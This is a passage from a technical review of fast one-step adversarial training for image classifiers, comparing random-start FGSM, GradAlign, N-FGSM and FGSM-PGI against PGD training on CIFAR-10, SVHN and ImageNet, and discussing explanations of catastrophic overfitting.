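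Wong and colleagues wondered why this worked when plain FGSM training, which also takes full-size steps, did not. They noticed that the two methods start from different points. A perturbation left over from other images isn't tailored to the new ones, so they guessed that any nonzero start might work. FGSM training reached 42.37% accuracy under PGD when it started from the previous batch's perturbation, and 44.01% when it started from random noise.

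Their final method draws uniform noise u over the whole ball, takes the gradient at the noisy image, and clips the result:

$$\delta = \text{clip}\big(u + 1.25\,\epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+u, y)),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big)$$

At a radius of 8/255, the step is 10/255. The network trains only on the altered images, with their true labels.

### How it differs from R+FGSM

Tramèr and colleagues had trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM, which uses half the radius for random signs and half for the gradient step, and reached only 18.0% accuracy under PGD-20. In an appendix, Wong and colleagues tested the noise and the step size separately on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, with ten training runs for each combination.

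| Noise | Step size | Accuracy under PGD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε/2 up or down | ε/2 | 34.6% | 36.1 |
| ε/2 up or down | ε | 26.5% | 32.5 |
| uniform in the ball | ε/2 | 72.9% | 10.4 |
| uniform in the ball | ε | 86.2% | 0.8 |

The type of noise mattered most. A longer step didn't help R+FGSM, but with uniform noise it added 13 points and made the runs much more consistent. The R+FGSM results had a standard deviation of 36 points around a mean of 35, so some runs must have produced fairly robust networks and others networks with almost no robustness. The single 18.0% result from 2017 could therefore easily have been different.

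Wong and colleagues blamed the narrow range of R+FGSM's perturbations. Each pixel ends up at −ε, 0 or ε, and a network can learn to resist those values without resisting the ones in between, which uniform noise also produces. Their appendix covers only MNIST, and its longer step is ε, while the final method uses 1.25ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disputed the explanation later that year.

### Results at 8/255

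The main experiments used a PreAct ResNet-18, which is smaller than the wide networks in earlier work. The test attack was untargeted PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, and an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly in all ten. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| One-step training | Clean | PGD-50, ten restarts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start, step ε | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
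| Zero start, step ε, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| Random start, step ε | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| Random start, step 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| Random start, step 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| Random start, step 2ε, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |

The random start raised robustness from zero to 44%, and the longer step added two points. But the recommended step is close to the point of failure. Robustness improved up to a step of 10/255, and steps above 11/255 ended in catastrophic overfitting. The two failed versions in the table, a zero start with a step of ε and a random start with a step of 2ε, both push every pixel to the limit unless its gradient is exactly zero.

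Stopping early partly rescued both versions. After each epoch, the program ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and ended training if accuracy suddenly dropped. The resulting networks were fairly robust, but their clean accuracy was only about 71%.

There is good evidence that the successful version's robustness is real. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3, one with random-start FGSM and one with PGD, and used mixed-integer linear programming to compute their exact robustness at 0.1. This method determines whether any perturbation within the radius changes the network's answer, so the result does not depend on the strength of an attack. The FGSM network was robust on 96.8% of images and the PGD network on 96.7%. The calculation at the full radius of 0.3 was too large to finish.

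Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the published CIFAR-10 networks. The one-step network's accuracy fell from 46.06% to 43.21%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues dropped by about as much, to 44.04%. A network whose score depended on masked gradients would probably have lost much more. The free-trained network's accuracy fell slightly more, from 46.19% to 41.47%.

The MNIST result at 0.3 held up less well under AutoAttack, which reduced the one-step network's accuracy from 88.77% to 82.93%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 88.50% accuracy under the same attack. That network was larger, which may explain some of the gap, and Croce and Hein did not test the small PGD network that Wong and colleagues had trained for comparison.

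### The claim of equality

The claim that one-step training matches PGD rests largely on a published figure, the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD-7 training. The new method reached 46.06%. Mądry and colleagues used a much wider network and a weaker test, PGD-20 without restarts. The one-step result is more impressive because it was measured with a stronger test, but the networks and training schedules also differed, so it is hard to tell what the training attack contributed.

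Wong and colleagues also ran PGD-7 training themselves, with their own network, fast schedule and test attack, and they report the result in the same table as their one-step result. In this like-for-like comparison, PGD-7 reached 50.69% in 68.8 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.06% in 12.17 minutes. The one-step network had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 83.81% against 82.46%. The older PGD figure had evidently understated what PGD training could do, so a one-step method that only matched that figure was still less robust than a network trained with PGD under the newer setup.

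Two other comparisons show almost the same gap. In each row below, the one-step and PGD-trained networks have the same architecture, were trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and were tested with the same attack. All the one-step methods are untargeted and use a random start.

| Experiment | Test attack | One-step | PGD-trained | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | PGD-20 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 4.7 |
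| Wong and colleagues | PGD-50, ten restarts | 46.06% | 50.69% | 4.6 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | PGD-50, ten restarts | 45.60% | 50.48% | 4.9 |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion averaged over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for each method, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They used ten-step PGD for training and stopped the one-step runs early where necessary. They also found that random-start FGSM training fails completely above a radius of 9/255.

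Running one-step training for longer to close the gap risks catastrophic overfitting. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 the random start only delays this overfitting, from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. Wong and colleagues' 30-epoch schedule ended well before that point.

### Where the time went

In the paper, training a network to 45% robust accuracy took about six minutes, compared with more than 80 hours for the original PGD code on the same hardware. Most of that speedup came from changes unrelated to the number of attack steps.

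Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast network training. The first, a cyclic learning rate, starts at zero, rises steadily to a maximum and falls back to zero, which lets a network converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second, half-precision arithmetic, stores many numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which newer graphics processors handle faster. Both techniques work with any of the three training methods. The next table shows the time each method needed to reach 45% accuracy under PGD.

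| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, fast techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, fast techniques | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| Random-start FGSM, fast techniques | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Training was about 780 times faster in the last row than in the first. Changing the schedule, the arithmetic and the network while keeping all seven PGD steps made it 284 times faster, and replacing the seven steps with one made it another 2.8 times faster. An epoch of one-step training took about a quarter as long as an epoch of PGD-7, as expected from the pass counts, but the one-step method needed 15 epochs instead of 10.

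The 284-fold reduction in training time came from running about 20 times fewer epochs, mainly thanks to the cyclic learning rate, and from making each epoch 14 times faster. Both half precision and a smaller network shortened the epochs, and the paper does not separate their effects. On ImageNet, where Wong and colleagues measured the effect of lower precision alone, it cut training time by only 17% for FGSM and 26% for free training. The smaller network was therefore probably responsible for much of the speed-up per epoch on CIFAR-10.

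PGD-7 can reach 45% robust accuracy in under 18 minutes, so one-step training saves 11 minutes at that level. PGD took 68.8 minutes in the earlier comparison because it trained a more robust network for 40 epochs. Free training was no longer faster than PGD, because it still needed 80 epochs even with the cyclic learning rate.

### ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four graphics cards and compared it with free training using m = 4. They also used smaller images in the early epochs, another DAWNBench technique. They again measured robust accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts.

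| Training | Radius | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| Free | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| Random-start FGSM | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| Free | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

The two methods gave nearly equal robustness, but clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower with FGSM training. The training times are not quite comparable, because the 12.14-hour run used mixed precision (a combination of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic) and the 52.20-hour run used single precision. With mixed precision for both, free training took 38.76 hours, which reduces FGSM's speed advantage from 4.3 times to 3.2 times.

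When Wong and colleagues applied their fast schedule to free training at 4/255, with about as much computation as FGSM, free training reached at most 27.8% robust accuracy. They did not tune the schedule for it, and they warned against concluding that the schedule and free training are incompatible.

These results don't show whether FGSM training matches PGD training, because they include no PGD-trained network. Shafahi and colleagues had trained one at 4/255, also a ResNet-50, with two PGD steps. It scored 36.4% under PGD-50 with a single restart, compared with 31.9% for their free-trained network. Under the same attack, the FGSM network of Wong and colleagues scored 30.3%, about six points below the two-step PGD network. The two papers used different training schedules, but free training scored almost the same in both (31.9% and 31.2%), so their tests seem comparable.

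Shafahi and colleagues note that a larger free-trained network, a ResNet-152, came within half a point of the two-step ResNet-50. They estimate that it took 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller free-trained network. That is about 120 hours, compared with 174 for two-step PGD, so using the larger network removed most of the time saving.

### What carries over to a least-likely target

The method of Wong and colleagues would probably keep most of its speed with a least-likely target, because the cyclic learning rate and half precision do not depend on the target, and the attack would need at most one extra forward pass.

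Wong and colleagues trained no network on targeted steps, so their accuracies do not carry over to least-likely-class training. The nearest evidence is Wang and Zhang's least-likely-class network, which used a step of ε and scored 12 points below its untargeted counterpart under PGD-7. Neither paper combined a least-likely target with a step of 1.25ε. In untargeted training, the longer step raised accuracy by two points. It enlarges the perturbation without changing its target, so it seems unlikely to make up 12 points. Neither paper established how long a least-likely-class step can be before training collapses.

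Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders do not need strong attacks during training. Their experiments tested only a rougher version of PGD's search for a high loss on the correct class, so they don't directly support using a least-likely target. A least-likely-class step has a different goal, and it was a much weaker attack in Wang and Zhang's tests. Lin and colleagues nevertheless added the least-likely target to random-start FGSM in 2024, with the stated aim of finding worst-case examples.

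## CIFAR-10, 2020: why random-start training collapses at larger radii

Wong and colleagues got random-start FGSM training to work on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Later in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks at every radius up to 16/255 and found that the method fails completely at 10/255 and above. They attributed catastrophic overfitting to the curvature of the loss and designed a penalty to prevent it. Other researchers have since disputed parts of their explanation. Both they and these critics used untargeted attacks in their experiments.

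### The radius sweep

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same network and fast schedule as Wong and colleagues. They trained five networks at each radius and attacked each at its training radius. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. A random start with a step of 1.25ε extended the range to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts was 0% at 10/255.

*Make Some Noise* repeated the sweep with three runs per radius and found the same pattern. The table gives its results under the same test attack.

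| Training | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-2 | 57.4% | 49.6% | 43.3% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD-10 | 58.9% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

A second gradient step postpones the failure but doesn't always prevent it. The PGD-2 average at 16/255 has a standard deviation of 13 points, so only some of the runs collapsed.

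Stopping training just before the collapse preserves some robustness. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests at 16/255, random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 under the same stopping rule. PGD-10 did not need early stopping and reached 33.24% without it, so the real gap is about 11 points, compared with about five at 8/255.

The safe radius also depends on the data and the network. In *Make Some Noise*, random-start training already failed at 6/255 on SVHN, the house-number dataset. At 8/255 it failed on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 with the wide network WRN-28-10. Wang and Zhang's untargeted random-start training had worked with that architecture and radius, but they used a step of ε instead of 1.25ε and a different schedule.

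The two papers report opposite results on ImageNet. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start network collapsed within about three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. In *Make Some Noise*, plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% and the random start reached 16.49%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so chance may have determined which method failed.

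### What happens during a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one plain FGSM training run at 8/255 through its 30 epochs. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so a single step solved the inner maximization problem almost as well as many steps. Afterwards the network was in the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017.

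The network loses its robustness on the training images too, so the name "overfitting" can mislead. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the problem as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training data. It also reports the same collapse in training with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary, so the problem is not unique to FGSM.

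Most studies measure robustness once per epoch, which makes the collapse look instantaneous. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* saved the weights of a plain FGSM run every 100 batches, about four times per epoch. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack's direction began to drift away from PGD's direction 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% as the network lost its robustness to PGD-10, so the three-step attack did not reveal the failure.

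### Does the random start add variety?

Wong and colleagues had credited the random start with adding variety to the training perturbations, which in plain FGSM always lie at corners of the ball.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD as usual and then moving each pixel of the finished perturbation to +ε or −ε, which puts the perturbation at a corner. Networks trained on these perturbations scored 50.64% at 8/255, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Training on corners alone is therefore harmless if the attack finds good corners.

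That result refutes the idea that training needs perturbations from inside the ball. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they need to be varied, because a corner that PGD reaches in ten steps may be much harder for a network to predict than one that FGSM reaches in one step from a known point.

*Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) removed another kind of variety by giving each image one fixed noise pattern throughout training instead of drawing new noise each time. The network still avoided collapse and scored 45.2% under PGD-50 with ten restarts, about the same as with fresh noise.

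### Does it shorten the perturbation?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that the random start helps mainly by reducing the perturbation's l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This norm can shrink even when some pixels still change by the full ε.

Their lemma gives the average squared change. Take one pixel whose noise u is uniform between −ε and ε, and suppose the gradient pushes it upwards by α. Before clipping, its total change is uniform between α − ε and α + ε. Clipping sets everything above ε to ε, which happens with probability α/(2ε). The mean squared change is therefore

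$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2] = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\left(\int_{\alpha-\epsilon}^{\epsilon} t^2\,dt + \alpha\,\epsilon^2\right) = \frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}$$

A downward push gives the same result by symmetry. For an image with d pixel values and any step size α between 0 and 2ε, the expected length has the upper bound

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

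The bound is close to the true average when the image has many pixels. The calculation assumes that the direction of the FGSM step at each pixel is independent of that pixel's noise, and it ignores the limits on valid brightness.

At the recommended step of 1.25ε, the three terms are 0.333ε², 0.781ε² and −0.326ε², which add up to 0.789ε². The square root is about 0.89ε, so at a radius of 8/255 the root-mean-square change is 7.1/255, whereas plain FGSM changes every pixel by 8/255. At a step of 2ε the formula gives exactly ε, so the noise no longer reduces the root-mean-square change, and Wong and colleagues' networks collapsed at that step size.

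A shorter perturbation should help because FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on trained networks by setting more and more of the pixel changes to zero while leaving the rest at 8/255. The approximation improved as the perturbation got shorter, even though the largest pixel change stayed the same.

If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. This was tested by training networks with a step of 7/255 and no noise. All the networks in this comparison used early stopping.

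| Training at 8/255 | Step | PGD-50, ten restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 8/255 | 36.35% |
| Plain FGSM | 7/255 | 45.35% |
| Random-start FGSM | 10/255 | 45.60% |

The last two results are within a standard deviation of each other, so at this radius a network can get the benefit of a random start without any randomness. However, a smaller step only partly solves the problem, because it confines training to a smaller ball, and at larger radii the network remains less robust than one trained with PGD.

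### Evidence against the length explanation

*Make Some Noise* challenged this account with N-FGSM, a method that makes the perturbations longer. N-FGSM draws uniform noise between −2ε and 2ε, adds a full step of ε and does not clip the result back into the ε-ball. The root-mean-square change is about 1.53ε, well above plain FGSM's ε, yet the networks did not collapse. Networks trained with a longer step but no added noise ended with zero robust accuracy.

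With the gradient step fixed at 1.25ε, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0.0% with noise of up to 0.5ε per pixel and 49.77% with noise of up to 2ε, although the larger noise made the perturbations about a third longer. Training collapsed again with a step of 1.5ε and noise of up to ε. In these experiments, training failed when the gradient step was large compared with the noise, regardless of the perturbation's total length. *Make Some Noise* suggests that strong noise smooths the loss surface, and its plots show a less distorted loss surface after training with N-FGSM than with random-start FGSM.

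Perturbation length also fails to explain the earlier MNIST results of Wong and colleagues. A similar calculation gives a root-mean-square change of 0.71ε for R+FGSM with its half-size random signs, and 0.82ε for uniform noise with a step of ε. Yet training with uniform noise, which gives the longer perturbation, produced far more robust networks.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps a network recover from a collapse rather than avoid one. In its experiment, training used FGSM without a random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network overfitted and recovered several times and remained robust, while random-start training without the PGD batches collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This shows that recovery is enough to make one-step training work, but not that the random start usually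 works by helping the network recover.

The shortening accounts for the benefit of the standard random start at 8/255, but it can't be used in general to predict which one-step methods will collapse.

### Gradient alignment

Since FGSM is guaranteed to be exact only if the gradient is constant across the ball, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient's direction changes between an image and a random point nearby:

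$$\text{alignment} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\right]$$

Here η is noise drawn uniformly from the ball. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so the two gradients became nearly perpendicular. At the same time, the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in the same direction.

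Gradient alignment is high in an untrained network, about 0.85 for the ResNet-18 in these experiments, which helps explain why one-step training works at first. The curvature that later defeats the attack must therefore develop during training.

To see how training collapses, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters, small patterns that the network slides across the image. At a radius of 10/255, it collapsed around epoch 6, so a collapse does not require a deep network or many weights. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

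They could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks, though He and colleagues later found one such channel in a collapsed ResNet.

### GradAlign

GradAlign adds the missing alignment to the training loss as a penalty:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\,\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at a radius of 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255. Because the cosine does not depend on the size of the gradients, a network cannot lower the penalty by making them smaller. The attack is FGSM with no random start.

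The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results without early stopping, again under PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at every radius tested, including 32/255, where the network could barely classify clean images. It also prevented collapse in runs of 200 epochs. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its accuracy was 44.54%, compared with 42.80% for random-start training, so masked gradients do not explain its advantage. It still fell short of PGD-10 by 2.5 points at the smaller radius and by more than four at the larger one.

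On SVHN at 8/255, random-start training scored zero, GradAlign 42.08%, and PGD-10 52.08%. GradAlign prevented the collapse but remained ten points below PGD-10.

The penalty is slow to compute. The weight update needs the derivative of an expression that already contains gradients with respect to the pixels, so the program has to backpropagate through its own backward pass. This made training take about three times as long as plain FGSM. Pan and Yao measured 5,612 seconds for GradAlign on CIFAR-10, 1,996 for plain FGSM and 6,954 for PGD training, so GradAlign took only about a fifth less time than PGD.

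### The backdoor account

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images, and the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever it sees that pattern. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a collapsed network has learned similar triggers without an attacker. They say the one-step perturbations contain patterns typical of each class, and the network learns to classify altered images by those patterns while keeping a separate route through its weights for clean images.

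*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) contains an earlier version of this idea. It links the collapse to features that separate the classes but stop doing so under attack.

Zhao and colleagues worked mainly at 16/255, with untargeted random-start FGSM and a related method. They compared the perturbation directions of different classes before and after a collapse. The classes were clearly separate in a stable network, but the measured distance between them fell to zero in a collapsed one. They interpreted this as evidence that a new path through the network had come to dominate the gradients.

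This measurement fits poorly with the trigger account, since a trigger should differ from class to class. They reply that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation. The random-label test by He and colleagues is more direct evidence that a collapsed network can predict the label from the perturbation.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the triggers. They kept a running average of each class's perturbation directions and changed the training loss to favour perturbations that differed from their class average. On CIFAR-10, this raised the final random-start network's accuracy from 0.00% to 21.00% under PGD-50 and from 0.00% to 14.76% under AutoAttack. The change also prevented collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a second network.

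They then borrowed two remedies from work on backdoors:

- Fine-tuning all the weights on clean images for one epoch after a collapse made it possible to resume one-step training. The final networks scored 21.75% under PGD-50, though the paper warns that collapse tends to recur after this treatment.
- Collapsed networks contained some weights far from the average size for their layer. A penalty on these outliers kept training stable in all three runs and gave 22.70% under PGD-50.

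The success of these remedies is indirect evidence, because a penalty can stabilise training for reasons other than the one it was designed to address. For example, fine-tuning on clean images would also move the weights away from a region of sharp curvature.

The same paper reports that GradAlign collapsed in all three of its runs at 16/255, compared with none in the 2020 experiments. The penalty may have been too weak, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion had also seen collapses at this radius when λ was too small. GradAlign's protection evidently depends on the training set-up.

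*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) gives a rival account, which attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights. It measured training loss and robust accuracy along a straight line from a running average of the network's recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the line, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Reversing the drift would therefore barely lower the training loss, which explains why a network doesn't recover by itself. This account is compatible with the trigger account, since a network that relies on triggers would also have a low training loss.

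### Least-likely targets

The sweep, the step-size comparison, the GradAlign results and the evidence for triggers all come from attacks that raise the loss on the true class. None of these experiments trained a network on steps towards the least-likely class.

The length formula also applies to least-likely-class steps, because it depends only on each pixel moving up or down by α, whichever label the gradient comes from. A least-likely-class step of 1.25ε from a random start therefore has the same root-mean-square change of 0.89ε.

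Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 results partly support the explanation based on perturbation length. As it would predict, least-likely-class training failed without a random start but not with one. But training towards the most confusing class worked even without a random start, on perturbations just as long as those in the failed least-likely-class training, so the direction of the step must matter as well.

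It is therefore unknown at what radius least-likely-class training with a random start would collapse. GradAlign would also need to be changed for this training, because its penalty aligns gradients of the loss on the true class, whereas the attack follows the gradient of the loss on the least likely class.

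## Repaired one-step methods measured against PGD, 2022 to 2026

By 2026, the best one-step methods came within half a percentage point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in less than half the training time. They supplement the random start of Wong and colleagues with changes such as stronger noise, a better starting point or a penalty in the loss. At radii well above 8/255, PGD training still produces clearly more robust networks. The three repairs described below, N-FGSM, FGSM-PGI and SORA, all use untargeted steps.

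### The FastAT Benchmark

Earlier comparisons of one-step methods often mixed different networks, schedules and amounts of training data. For the FastAT Benchmark of April 2026, Pan and Yao rewrote over twenty methods in a single codebase and allowed no extra training images. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They trained every network for 100 epochs and ran each method three times.

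The paper does not state the radius, but it is very probably the usual 8/255. Its plain PGD-trained network scored 44.33% under AutoAttack, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network at that radius. The table gives average accuracies for the main methods.

| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD-50 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
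| Plain FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| Random-start FGSM | 48.27% | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 53.12% | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 30 |
| GradAlign | 52.87% | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| FGSM-PGI | 55.82% | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
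| PGD | 46.31% | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

FGSM-RS-CS penalises sudden changes in the training loss. LIET removes information about the label during training. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, measured over a whole batch.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Most of the repaired methods easily do so against the plain PGD result, but that comparison may be unfair. Pan and Yao say that every method used weight averaging, which means testing a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones. But their results list PGD training both with and without it, so the plain PGD network apparently lacked the weight averaging that the one-step networks had. Weight averaging raised PGD's accuracy under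 AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by six points.

The best one-step methods roughly match PGD training with weight averaging. LIET is 0.5 points behind on CIFAR-10, 0.3 behind on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI is within about 0.6 points on all three. NuAT has the highest one-step score on CIFAR-10 but is more than 12 points behind PGD on CIFAR-100.

The ranking also depends on the test attack. Six one-step methods beat the weight-averaged PGD network on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 to 1.8 points under PGD-50, but none did under AutoAttack. All the networks were trained with label smoothing. *Imbalanced Gradients* found in 2020 that smoothing can raise accuracy under PGD without a matching gain under stronger attacks. Smoothing may therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy from PGD-50 to AutoAttack, though not why the drop is larger for the one-step methods.

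The benchmark is less informative about stability because Pan and Yao tested the weights that had scored best under PGD-10 on held-out images. Its scores therefore don't show whether a network collapsed later in training. This is probably why plain FGSM scored 37.28%, although it usually falls to zero by the end of training at 8/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM scored 37.07% under AutoAttack at its best epoch and 0.00% at its last.

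### N-FGSM: stronger noise and no clipping

N-FGSM takes no more computation than random-start FGSM. With η standing for its uniform noise of up to 2ε per pixel, it trains on the image

$$x + \eta + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)$$

Without clipping to the ball, a pixel can move by up to 24 brightness levels at a radius of 8/255. *Make Some Noise* justifies this by treating the noise as data augmentation, like the random cropping and flipping that image classifiers usually train with. On this view, the attack starts from the noisy image and consists only of the step of size ε. Test attacks still stay inside the original ball.

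The least-likely-class recipe clips the perturbation after adding the noise and the step. With noise of up to ε, clipping reduces the step's average contribution from ε to 0.75ε, because it shortens the step wherever the noise already points the same way.

Stronger noise makes this reduction larger. With noise of up to 2ε, a quarter of the pixels have noise above ε and end at the upper limit whether or not the attack takes its step. The step's average contribution falls to 0.5ε, and it would fall to 0.25ε with noise of up to 4ε. The perturbation then consists mostly of noise. Without clipping, the step contributes ε however strong the noise is.

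Experiments in *Make Some Noise* are consistent with this calculation. Clipping made the perturbations more like pure noise, and it reduced robust accuracy more as the noise got stronger. Training on noise alone gave little protection except at small radii.

A least-likely-class method could also drop the clipping by using y_LL in place of y in the gradient. This would restore the missing quarter of the average step, but the method would still target the least likely class. Clipping cannot explain why Wang and Zhang found the least-likely-class attack much weaker than untargeted FGSM, because they measured it without a random start, where clipping to the ball removes nothing.

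### Larger radii

Random-start FGSM collapses at 10/255 and above. N-FGSM avoids this collapse but does not match PGD training. The table shows results from *Make Some Noise* for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked with PGD-50 using ten restarts. GAT penalizes the distance between the network's outputs for the clean and altered images.

| Training | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 |
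|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 32.1% | 27.7% |
| N-FGSM with GAT | 51.8% | 45.0% | 38.7% | 32.7% | 27.9% |
| PGD-10 | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 36.0% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM alone is about three points behind PGD-10 at 8/255 and 4.5 points behind at 16/255. Adding GAT closes the gap at the two smallest radii, but PGD-10 is still ahead by more than three points at 14/255 and by more than four at 16/255. These figures may overstate the robustness of the version with GAT, since methods with penalties of this kind tended to lose more accuracy than PGD training did when Pan and Yao switched from evaluating with PGD to evaluating with AutoAttack.

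N-FGSM still had 15.3% robust accuracy at 24/255, but only 40.2% accuracy on clean images. Its default settings did not work everywhere. A WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 needed the noise raised to 4ε, and SVHN needed a smaller step at the two largest radii.

A one-step method that avoids collapse can still suffer from robust overfitting, a slower problem in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. In a longer training run at 8/255, N-FGSM scored 48.5% at its best epoch and 36.6% at its last. PGD training has the same problem, so comparisons between N-FGSM and PGD depend on when training stops.

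### FGSM-PGI: starting from an earlier perturbation

A two-step PGD attack is like FGSM with a starting point that another gradient has already improved. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* describes FGSM-PGI, which gets a similar start without the extra gradient by reusing perturbations from earlier in training. One version borrows them from the previous batch, as Wong and colleagues had tried. A second stores one perturbation δ for each training image and starts from it in the next epoch:

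$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \text{clip}\big(\delta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{old}}, y)),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big)$$

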